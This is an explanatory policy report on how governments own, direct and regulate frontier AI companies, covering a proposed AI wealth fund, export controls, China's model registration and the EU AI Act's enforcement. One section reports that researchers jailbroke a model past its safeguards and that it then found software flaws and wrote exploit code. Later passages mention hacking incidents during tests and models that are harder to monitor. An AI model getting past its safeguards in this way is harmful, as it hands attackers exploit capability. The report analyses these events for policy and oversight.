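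Companies would pay this one-time tax in newly issued shares. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis by the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, explains the arithmetic. To give the Treasury a 50% stake, a company with 100 shares would have to create 100 new ones and hand them all over. An investor with 10 shares would see their stake fall from 10% to 5%. Since the company would receive no money for the new shares, each old one should lose about half its value. If the company later issued 10 shares to its employees, it would owe the Treasury another 10, so the public's stake would stay at half. For a 5% stake, the same company would need to create only about 5.3 new shares.

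A seven-member commission would manage the fund, vote its shares and place representatives on company boards. The president would choose the commissioners from lists drawn up by the leaders of the Senate and the House, and no more than four could belong to one party. The board representatives would promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency. They could put these goals ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not successfully sue them for it.

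The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that the fund could pay out 5% of its value each year. That is $350 billion, or slightly more than $1,000 for every American. By the same calculation, a 5% stake in the AI companies would pay each person about $100. Sanders argues that taxpayers could not lose money if AI companies fell in value, and they would indeed have paid nothing for the shares. But the bill bars any payment that would require the fund to sell shares, and many fast-growing companies reinvest their profits instead of paying dividends, so the fund could lack the cash to make its payments.

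Opponents would probably challenge the tax as a taking. Courts generally do not treat taxes as takings, but in 1916 the Supreme Court left room for an exception for a tax so arbitrary that it amounts to confiscation. A tax that takes half of a company would be an unusual test of that exception.

The courts may never have to decide, because the bill has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Senate. Sanders introduced it on 18 June 2026, and it went to the Senate Finance Committee the same day, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026). It will lapse on 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

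### When the regulator owns shares

Suppose the federal government owns 5% of a company worth $852 billion, and a federal agency fines the company $1 million for skipping a required safety test. That is the most California can charge for one violation. The Treasury collects the $1 million, and its 5% stake loses about $50,000 in value. The government still comes out ahead, as it would even if it owned half the company.

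The larger conflict arises if the news alarms customers and investors. If the company loses 2% of its value, the government's 5% stake falls by $852 million, while a 50% stake would fall by about $8.5 billion. Delaying a dangerous model or publishing a damaging test result could have the same effect, so the government would have a financial reason to avoid actions that protect the public. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) makes the related point that a stake gives the government an incentive to help these companies grow.

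The government already has an interest in every company's profits because it taxes them at 21%, but a 5% stake would make that interest more visible. Few people know how much tax a company pays, whereas anyone can look up its share price, and politicians can take credit when it rises. Trump has already claimed that the Intel stake made the country $60 billion. If an official opened an investigation into a part-owned company and its share price fell, the official might have to explain the government's loss the next day.

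Sometimes the same department would be both shareholder and regulator. In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to give nine quantum computing companies about $2 billion in grants in exchange for shares. In June it used export controls against Anthropic. If it had owned shares in one of Anthropic's rivals, nobody could have been sure whether it acted to protect its investment.

If the government held equal stakes in all the leading companies, as OpenAI suggested, it would have less reason to favour one of them, but it would also have a reason to protect the whole group from newcomers. Sanders's bill bars the commission from coordinating competing companies' conduct, but the commission's representatives would sit on all their boards with the same instructions. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban.

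One remedy is a passive, ring-fenced fund. A passive fund owns shares but does not use them to influence the company. For example, it could hold non-voting shares or vote in the same proportions as the other shareholders. A ring-fenced fund has its own managers, who may not discuss investigations with regulators. A fixed formula determines its payouts, and no regulator's budget depends on the fund.

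No existing arrangement is both passive and protected from outside pressure. The Intel stake is mostly passive, but it lacks that protection because the Commerce Department negotiated it. Sanders's commission would have some protection, because the president could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct, and they could not own shares in AI companies. But it would take an active role, since Sanders wants the public to have a say in how the companies behave. OpenAI's idea could be both passive and protected, depending on terms that the company has not published. Trump ordered plans for a national wealth fund in February 2025, but no formal fund exists and an executive order cannot create one, according to Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cited in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*.

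A ring fence would not remove the conflict entirely. The president would probably still appoint the heads of both the fund and the regulator, and voters would receive the payments. On Sanders's figures, a safety rule that lowered the value of AI companies by 10% would cost a family of four about $400 a year. Many families might accept that, but politicians would have a new reason to hesitate before imposing such a rule. With a passive fund, the state also gives up any say over which models a company releases, so the fund would not satisfy people who want state ownership as a means of control.

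Abu Dhabi shows that a state can share in the gains without most of these difficulties. Its investment firm MGX, the early investor with the $20 billion paper gain, owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Abu Dhabi bought the shares like any other investor, and it does not regulate how these companies develop their models in the United States.

### A public laboratory beside private ones

The state could build a public laboratory without taking over private companies, so it would owe no compensation. Schneier and Sanders point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories. Such a laboratory could publish its methods and training data, and work on problems that matter to the public but earn little money. It would also train public employees to build large models, so they could tell whether a company's account of its own testing was plausible. Officials who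 have only read about the subject may struggle to do this.

A state laboratory would find it difficult to keep up with the frontier. It would need new money for every generation of models, and it would compete with private companies for the same researchers. Training Switzerland's Apertus, a model that public institutions released in 2025, took less than a tenth of the computing power at which California's law begins to apply. A small model can still be useful to schools or hospitals, but a state that builds one learns less about the dangers of the largest models.

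A public laboratory would not slow the private companies, and in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, adding a competitor usually makes a disaster more likely. The state would also have to follow its own safety rules and accept inspection by a body that did not answer to the laboratory's managers. Otherwise it would hold companies to stricter rules than its own laboratory.

### Would ownership give the public control?

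Schneier and Sanders argue that under public ownership the most important models would serve the public instead of shareholders. Congress could oversee the models, and they would not need advertising money. Adam Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, replies that control would pass to politicians, who could influence the models' answers. He notes that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Keeping a steel plant open is very different from censorship, but it shows that officials will use a stake for political ends.

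Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon supports Thierer's side. The company could refuse to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance because it was a separate organisation with its own owners. The government could dismiss the managers of a state laboratory for the same refusal. Schneier and Sanders can fairly answer that private companies already hold great power and that nobody elected their executives. But public ownership would bring public control only if legislators and courts could find out what the laboratory was doing and stop it, because voters cannot judge secret work and elections are years apart.

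The case for sharing the gains depends partly on whether AI resembles oil. Sanders's bill describes AI as a public resource because companies built it from humanity's books, art and computer code. DeHaven objects that Norway and Alaska filled their public wealth funds with revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled, whereas Sanders would take shares in companies that other people paid for. Thierer prefers broad taxes, which would raise money without giving officials a vote in company decisions. Taxes are a good answer to most of the argument for shares, but they work less well when a company grows enormously for years before it owes much tax on profits, because its shareholders become rich in the meantime.

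Security is an argument both for and against state ownership. One site is easier to protect than six, but a spy who got into a single national project might steal everything, and one design mistake could affect every user. Keeping rival teams within the project could reduce the risk from design mistakes because the teams could check each other's work, although they might also begin to race. The United States set up such rival teams for nuclear weapons in 1952, when it created the Livermore laboratory to compete with Los Alamos.

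Whether state ownership would reduce racing depends on what happens abroad. In the simplest case of Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which no team knows anyone's capability, safety falls as the product of the number of teams and their enmity rises. With six companies, an enmity of 0.25 and a capability range of 1, the product is 1.5 and the chance of disaster is 33%. If governments merge the companies into one American and one Chinese project, and enmity stays the same, the chance falls to zero. But if each government sees the other's success as a catastrophe, enmity rises to 1, the product to 2 and the chance of disaster to 50%. Reducing six teams to two therefore helps only if enmity less than triples. This is a good reason to prefer Belfield's plan, which includes agreements with adversaries, to a purely national project.

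Thierer's main economic objection to state-built AI is that officials would choose which ideas to pursue, while in a market many companies can try different ones. Some of today's leading AI companies were almost unknown a few years ago, and a government planning the industry then might well have overlooked them. Schneier and Sanders answer that public laboratories have produced major advances in spaceflight and nuclear power, and that rival companies waste money and electricity by training very similar models. But spaceflight and nuclear programmes had fairly clear technical goals, whereas people are still discovering what AI is useful for. A state project seems better suited to a defined task, such as protecting the power grid from AI-assisted attacks, than to developing every product people might want.

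## How do states direct AI companies they do not own?

A government that owns no shares in a frontier AI company can still influence whom it serves, what it builds for the army and when it releases a model. Soft nationalization is the growth of this control through contracts, permits, security powers and pressure, without a takeover. Researchers who developed the idea in 2024, mainly as a forecast of American policy, sorted the state's levers by what they control:

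- management, from inspections and resident officials to board seats and a say in who runs the company;
- operations, including permission for large training runs, limits on who may use a model, and control over computing power;
- security, such as clearances for staff, secrecy for research and the power to shut a model down;
- money, through minority stakes, shares with special voting rights, or taxes written for AI companies.

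Each group contains mild and harsh levers. A government worried about a company's customers might first ask for a list of them, then require identity checks, then insist on approving each large contract, and finally hand distribution to a public agency. The forecast was that the US government would use harsher levers as its security fears grew, and would combine levers from several groups. In one scenario, the United States learns that China has swarms of armed drones and responds by requiring security clearances for AI researchers, putting officials on company boards and rationing advanced chips.

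The forecasters thought a government takeover unlikely because it would be expensive and hard to get through the courts, and because some of the leading laboratories belong to much larger firms such as Google. Officials would also fear slowing the research that had put the country ahead. They could achieve most of their security aims with less drastic measures, so they would keep a takeover as a last resort.

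One objection is that the term is too broad. Safety inspections do not nationalize airlines, and a company that wins a government contract is still private. The term fits best when officials steer specific decisions at one company without a rule that also binds its competitors.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* divides the American path into three stages. The government first uses tests and reports to see what the companies are doing. It then requires its consent for some releases, and finally draws the companies into classified work and military supply. The article argues that the United States is already on this path, and predicts that crises will move it along more than legislation will.

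### The powers Washington can use

The mildest way the US government directs AI companies is by setting conditions on what it buys. Executive Order 14319 of July 2025 limits federal agencies to language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and lets them charge a vendor for removing a model that breaks those terms. A company that does not sell to the government can ignore the order. The Pentagon went well beyond a customer's usual powers when it labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after their dispute over military use.

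The Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the president to make companies accept defence orders and fill them before other work. It also lets him demand information about an industry. President Biden used this power in 2023 to make developers report their safety tests and large computing clusters. Trump scrapped the reporting requirements and had not invoked the act by July 2026, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, although Pentagon officials had threatened Anthropic with it earlier in the year. Lawyers disagree about whether the act could force a company to build a version of a model that it does not sell.

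Export controls restrict what companies may send abroad. They also cover "deemed exports", which occur when someone in the United States gives controlled technology to a foreign national. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security normally writes general rules, but it can also privately notify one company, through an "is-informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The letter takes effect without any public rule.

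In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 added voluntary testing of AI models before release. The White House had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). According to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), that draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model, some industry officials wanted 14, and the signed order allows 30. The government and the developer then choose trusted partners to receive the model before the general public, so the public may wait longer than 30 days.

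The newest tool is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026) reports that he chose Jay Clayton to lead it. A president can create such a body to coordinate agencies, but only Congress can give it new powers over companies, so the Force must rely mainly on existing powers.

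The US government directs AI companies partly through the Justice Department, where a memorandum of 13 October set up a Super Intelligence Task Force. The task force is the department's main contact with the Force, and it recommends which AI-related offences prosecutors should pursue first. If the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it before they open an AI investigation, bring charges or settle a case. The National Law Review expects this to slow investigations and to give companies' lawyers another office to approach. This might benefit companies with political connections in Washington.

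| Lever | Legal basis | Use by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement terms | Contract and procurement law, Executive Order 14319 | In use for federal purchases |
| Defense Production Act | The 1950 statute | Used for reporting under Biden; threatened, but not invoked by July 2026, under Trump |
| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it | Used against two Anthropic models in June 2026 |
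| Testing before release | Executive Order 14409, which makes it voluntary | In use, alongside informal requests to delay |
| Super Intelligence Force | The president's power to coordinate agencies | Announced in October 2026 |

### Why did Claude Fable 5 go offline?

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for public use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. On 12 June the company received an is-informed letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, that required it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

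Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The Commerce Department also threatened criminal charges, according to the headline of PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

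The letter did not detail the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest explanation and traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers. They had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Fable 5 then identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave a House committee a slightly different account in July. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. The two accounts are compatible, because the Amazon report could have prompted the evaluation. The jailbreak therefore very probably triggered the suspension.

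It is much less clear that the jailbreak justified the order. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If this is right, foreign spies could get elsewhere almost everything the order denied them. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, and Kessler did not describe the government's evidence in enough detail for outsiders to compare it with Anthropic's.

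A fairly narrow fix was enough to end the dispute, which suggests that the danger was fairly narrow too and gives Anthropic's version some support. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. On 26 June the department let approved US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models.

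Anthropic also made some wider promises. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the department's letter of 26 June, which cites the company's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Anthropic later specified that it would give government testers earlier access and staff support, warn promptly of serious jailbreaks, and provide computing power for official research. It might have offered some of this anyway, since it had worked with government testers for nearly two years, but it was bargaining with a department that could keep its best products off the market.

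The legal basis for the order is disputed. The department cited a provision on temporary controls for emerging technology, and another on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide. The law firm adds that the bureau's own advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. Congress was also considering a bill to let the bureau regulate remote access, which suggests that the bureau did not already have that power.

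The department's best reply is probably that a rival with only access to a model can extract part of its ability through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because export rules do not treat giving a foreigner the machine-readable form of a program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can, with much work, reconstruct the original code from it. A customer with employees in Canada made a similar argument against the order in a lawsuit filed on 23 June.

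### How did GPT-5.6 get the government's assent?

OpenAI had begun showing its next model, GPT-5.6, to the administration before Fable 5 went offline. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, then asked the company to restrict the model to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the model's abilities resembled those of Mythos. Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June, and reportedly wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

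OpenAI opened the limited preview on 26 June. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), it said it had told officials which partners were taking part. The federal testing office, then still called CAISI, examined the model while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced a public launch for 9 July.

A source described this to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) as a green light from the administration. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. The official was formally right, since no law obliged OpenAI to wait and nobody has produced a permit. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model if they did not take the voluntary route.

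A made-up example shows how such a threat works. Suppose a model would earn its developer $10 million a day, so a 13-day delay costs $130 million. If the developer refuses to wait, the government might shut the model down for 18 days, which would cost $180 million. The developer should then agree to wait only if it thinks a shutdown is at least 72% likely. But a sudden shutdown also drives customers away. If that costs another $220 million, the total is $400 million, and the developer should agree once the chance of a shutdown passes about one in three. The government therefore doesn't need to use its power often, as long as companies remember the last time it did.

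Executive Order 14409's disclaimer of mandatory licensing does little to rule out such threats. In the White House's text, the disclaimer covers only the section on testing, and Section 5(a) preserves each agency's existing legal powers, including export controls. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form", and the summer's events justify that cautious wording.

In practice, the United States therefore has pre-release approval for models with the strongest hacking abilities, though no statute requires it. This conclusion rests on only two cases. Altman called the process productive, although OpenAI had objected to making it the long-term norm.

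### When discretion helps a company

The department that took Fable 5 off the market has also used its licensing power to help chip makers. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Trump said the government would take a quarter of the revenue. The department then began judging licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

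Details came out only in November 2026, when the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, together about a quarter of the total. Both firms are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since halted its H200 shipments to China.

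A month after that date, the department cut off Anthropic's customers everywhere, including in allied countries, citing the risk of foreign military intelligence. There may be a defensible reason for treating the two cases differently. Supporters of chip sales argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and an H200's abilities are known, whereas a new model's are partly unknown. But the department never had to explain that reasoning in a rule that both companies could read.

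The records do not prove favouritism. AMD also received approvals, and a lobbyist can persuade officials with a sound argument. The Megaspeed case is more awkward for the Commerce Department. Its agents spent months investigating the company, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, over suspected chip smuggling. According to *The New York Times*, they stopped after Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The department put Megaspeed on its export blacklist on 23 November, after press coverage of the case.

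Export licences are normally confidential, so a company cannot see what its rival asked for or received. This gives companies good reason to invest in access to officials. On 16 November the department wrote a general rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. Every company can see the same terms in the rule, which is not the case with a private letter.

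### Has the 2024 forecast held up?

The forecast was right about the general direction. The government gained early access to new models and a say in who used them without buying a company. The models' hacking ability prompted this, which fits the forecasters' emphasis on national security. Even the harsher management levers they described now have a partial example at a chip maker. Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November, while the board looked into reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted him. Without a special share or board seat, Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors to take him back, and he returned 11 days later.

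The forecast was less accurate about chips, since its scenarios had Washington tightening China's access as rivalry grew. Federal control has also eased at times. Trump dropped Biden's reporting duties in 2025, and the controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days. The government has not used many of the harsher measures, such as compulsory clearances or permits for training runs. The claim that a takeover would be a last resort is also untested, because the country has not had an AI crisis severe enough to make lighter measures look inadequate.

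### How China directs private AI firms

China has had more of these powers, and for longer. The Cairo Review describes China's approach as "state steering" and argues that Beijing has little need to seize companies it can already guide through registration, public purchasing and access to computing power. A takeover might also drive away the researchers who made the company valuable.

Registration is the closest Chinese equivalent of American pre-release testing. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Officials interpret that description broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots. The company applies to its local branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which can test the model before the application goes to the national office. The rule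 exempts models that a company uses only for research or internal work.

A company cannot lawfully launch a public chatbot in China until the regulator accepts its filing, so in practice the filing is an approval. A technical standard, made national in 2025, says the company should prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, which range from discrimination and privacy violations to inciting subversion of the state. In a sample of at least 1,000 answers, at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

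The state also invests. In January 2025 it created a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion), and several city governments put money into the model developer Zhipu that spring. An investor can attach conditions, such as moving part of the business to a particular city, but officials have less of this influence over companies that do not need the money. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund run by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, who paid for its early models from the fund's profits. In February 2025 Alibaba announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI within three years, more than six times the size of the national fund.

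Special management shares give the state influence for almost no money. A state body typically takes about 1% of a subsidiary, with a board seat and a say over content. In the best-known examples, state bodies acquired such stakes in a ByteDance company in 2021 and an Alibaba media unit in 2023. Both businesses publish news, video or other content. The stakes give officials direct access to the parent company, but they are weak evidence about who controls its AI research.

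Beijing often guides companies' chip purchases informally, through instructions that it gives in meetings and does not publish. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the internet regulator had told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Two months later Reuters reported that data centres with state funding would have to use domestic chips. In January 2026, according to Reuters, officials conditionally allowed some firms to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. A Chinese company that wanted H200s needed consent from both Beijing and Washington, which may help explain why none of the chips had arrived by May.

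This guidance can set a company back. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from Huawei, a Chinese supplier. The training failed for technical reasons, and DeepSeek returned to Nvidia's chips for that stage. The state got some of what it wanted, because DeepSeek kept trying to use Huawei's chips to run the finished model, but the private company bore the losses from the failed training.

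Within these limits, the companies compete hard. Chinese developers cut prices sharply in 2024 after DeepSeek undercut them. In January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model for anyone to download, and Alibaba responded within days with a new model that it said beat an earlier DeepSeek one. The government limits what the models may say and influences which chips the companies use, but it has not picked a single winner. According to the Cairo Review, the main danger is that too much state direction could weaken the private initiative that made these firms useful to the state.

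### Can a company know the rule in advance?

A Chinese company preparing a public chatbot knows more about what officials require than an American company preparing a model with strong hacking abilities. The Chinese company knows before launch that it must apply and to whom, and it can read the standard, run the tests and see whether it meets the pass marks. It cannot be sure how an official will judge a politically sensitive answer or how long the process will take.

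In the United States, the National Security Agency sets the hacking threshold for a "covered frontier model" through a classified process. A developer can ask whether its model meets the threshold, but it cannot examine the threshold while planning the model. The framework for voluntary testing was still unpublished in September. Anthropic worked with government testers for weeks before launching Fable 5 but learned of the licence requirement only three days after the launch.

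In both China and the United States, companies know least about the rules in the areas that officials consider most important to national security. Chinese firms may learn in a meeting that they can't buy certain chips, then see officials relax the ban months later, with no written rule to consult either time. American chip exporters also face case-by-case decisions, but they can check published regulations to see which products need a licence.

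Washington could give AI companies more advance notice of its rules without waiting for Congress or copying China's content rules, which are clearly written but require censorship. Mayer Brown suggests that once the government has identified the technical features that concern it, the Bureau of Industry and Security could publish a control based on them in an existing category for newly restricted technology. Anthropic, OpenAI and their rivals could then check a model against the same threshold before releasing it.

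## How do binding rules for competing AI companies work?

A company can tell from a published threshold whether a rule covers it. To be enforceable, the rule must also specify what the company has to do and what evidence it has to produce. Someone must then check that evidence, and a breach must have a consequence.

California's SB 53 requires AI companies above certain computing and revenue thresholds to follow their own safety frameworks and to publish a report with each new model summarising their risk assessments. If a company's framework promises to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and the company skips the test for one release, a careful reader of the report might notice the missing test. The Attorney General could then sue.

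Checking compliance is the weakest part of this rule, because no official routinely inspects the company. If the company falsely claimed to have run the test, the state would probably find out only from an employee. SB 53 protects employees who report breaches.

### The rules side by side

The table shows the main rules as they stood in early December 2026.

| | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act (federal bill) |
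|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | All providers on the EU market; stricter duties above 10^25 operations, or if the Commission designates a model | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; stricter duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Much as in California | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with two stricter tiers based on revenue and AI spending |
| What they must do | Document the model and adopt a copyright policy; under the stricter duties, also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and secure it | Publish and follow a safety framework | Publish and follow a safety framework | Publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements |
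| Evidence | Technical documents, a public summary of training data, and incident reports within 2 to 15 days under the EU's code of practice | A report on each new model; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | A report on each new model; incident reports within 72 hours | A report on each new model; incident reports within 72 hours; a published audit |
| Who checks | The European Commission's AI Office | The state Attorney General | A new state office and the Attorney General | Outside auditors, the Commerce Department, and federal and state attorneys general |
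| What follows a breach | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or recall of the model | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Up to $1 million per violation per day; up to $10 million per day for breaking an emergency order |
| Status | Duties began in August 2025, enforcement on 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In committee |

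The EU's stricter duties address large-scale harms, including loss of control and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The American laws concentrate on catastrophic risks, which they define much as California does. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the EU rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any American state law.

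Illinois's SB 315, which legislators passed in May 2026, has much the same core as the laws in California and New York but also requires outside audits. CSIS reports that the first version of New York's bill included an audit requirement, which the legislature removed after fierce opposition, and that California added one to its bill in July 2025 but took it out before the final vote.

The revenue tests leave a gap, because a new laboratory could raise $3 billion from investors and train a very powerful model before it sold anything. With no revenue, it would not have to publish a framework in California. Under the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer counts as large if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. The laboratory would therefore avoid the stricter duties there too. In both cases it would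 still have to report serious incidents and publish a report when it released the model.

California and New York also let each company write the framework that it must follow, so a company can lower its own standard if it publishes the change and its reasons. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. California's SB 53 was already in force and did not prevent the change. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks. A yearly audit would check whether a company followed its framework, and the largest companies would also need a government-licensed verifier to judge whether the framework was good enough.

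These rules restrict companies much more than they do the state. The FRONTIER Act excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and the EU's AI Act does not cover AI used solely for military or national security purposes.

The bill limits how federal officials can stop a private model. The Commerce Secretary could suspend one that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", but no other federal official, including the president, could use another power to stop a model for that reason. Officials might still get around this by giving a different reason. The order against Claude Fable 5, for example, cited exports that might reach foreign military intelligence.

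### Would a fine change a company's decision?

The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly turnover, or €1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of €50 billion. If the company sees a 20% chance that regulators will catch it and impose the maximum fine, its expected fine is €300 million. If it can earn €500 million by releasing a model early without a proper evaluation, it is €200 million better off on average. As in the two-firm race, the expected penalty has to exceed the gain, so the fine alone deters this company only if the chance of paying it is above one in three.

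Actual fines may be much smaller than the maximum. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in July the Commission fined Google €890 million under another law, the Digital Markets Act. That was about 0.25% of the group's 2025 revenue, although the law allows up to 10%. Even if regulators were certain to catch the company in the example, a 0.25% fine would cost it €125 million, less than it gained from the early release.

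The Commission's power to restrict market access adds to the cost of breaking the rules. Suppose the company sells €12 billion a year in the EU and the Commission takes its model off the market for three months. The company loses €3 billion in sales but saves €500 million in running costs, so the restriction costs it €2.5 billion on top of the fine.

| If regulators catch the company | Cost to the company | Expected cost at a 20% chance | Chance needed to outweigh a €500 million gain |
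|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 0.25% | €125 million | €25 million | Impossible |
| Fine of 3% | €1.5 billion | €300 million | 33% |
| Fine of 7% | €3.5 billion | €700 million | 14% |
| Fine of 3% and three months off the EU market | €4 billion | €800 million | 12.5% |

The AI Act already sets a maximum fine of 7% for banned uses of AI. Since 2 December 2026, these have included systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). The higher fine would deter the early release in this example, but it doesn't apply when a company fails to evaluate a general-purpose model.

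A restriction has no fixed upper limit, and it can cut off the profits from an early release while the company is still earning them. It also hurts European hospitals, banks and other customers that depend on the model, so officials may be reluctant to use it. A company with few European customers would lose little from it.

The American penalties are fixed sums, so they burden the largest companies least. A company that broke one FRONTIER Act duty for 90 days would owe at most $90 million. With a 20% chance of paying, its expected loss would be $18 million, which is trivial for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue. A company with $60 million in annual revenue could owe a year's revenue after 60 days.

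An emergency order under the bill would deter much better. Violating one would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so deliberately could go to prison for up to ten years. Outsiders can easily see whether a suspended model is still on sale, so the company could hardly expect a violation to go unnoticed. A skipped test or secret internal use of the model would be much harder to detect, so better inspection may deter those breaches more than larger fines would.

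### What has the EU done with its powers?

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It usually starts by requesting information. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The Commission can then order the company to reduce a risk and, in an extreme case, restrict or recall the model.

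The EU's AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) dates them to 29 August, while *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to 24 August. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office. The other set covered security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. Companies risk fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

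The EU's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's hacking incidents after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. But the act also requires providers of the most capable models to assess serious risks from development as well as from use. The Commission has the stronger case if a model was already on sale in Europe, because the exemption covers only work done before that.

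In November the Commission asked both companies for more detail on how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, summarises these questions. It also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, some researchers and two members of the European Parliament call on the Commission to use its full range of powers, including fines and removal from the market.

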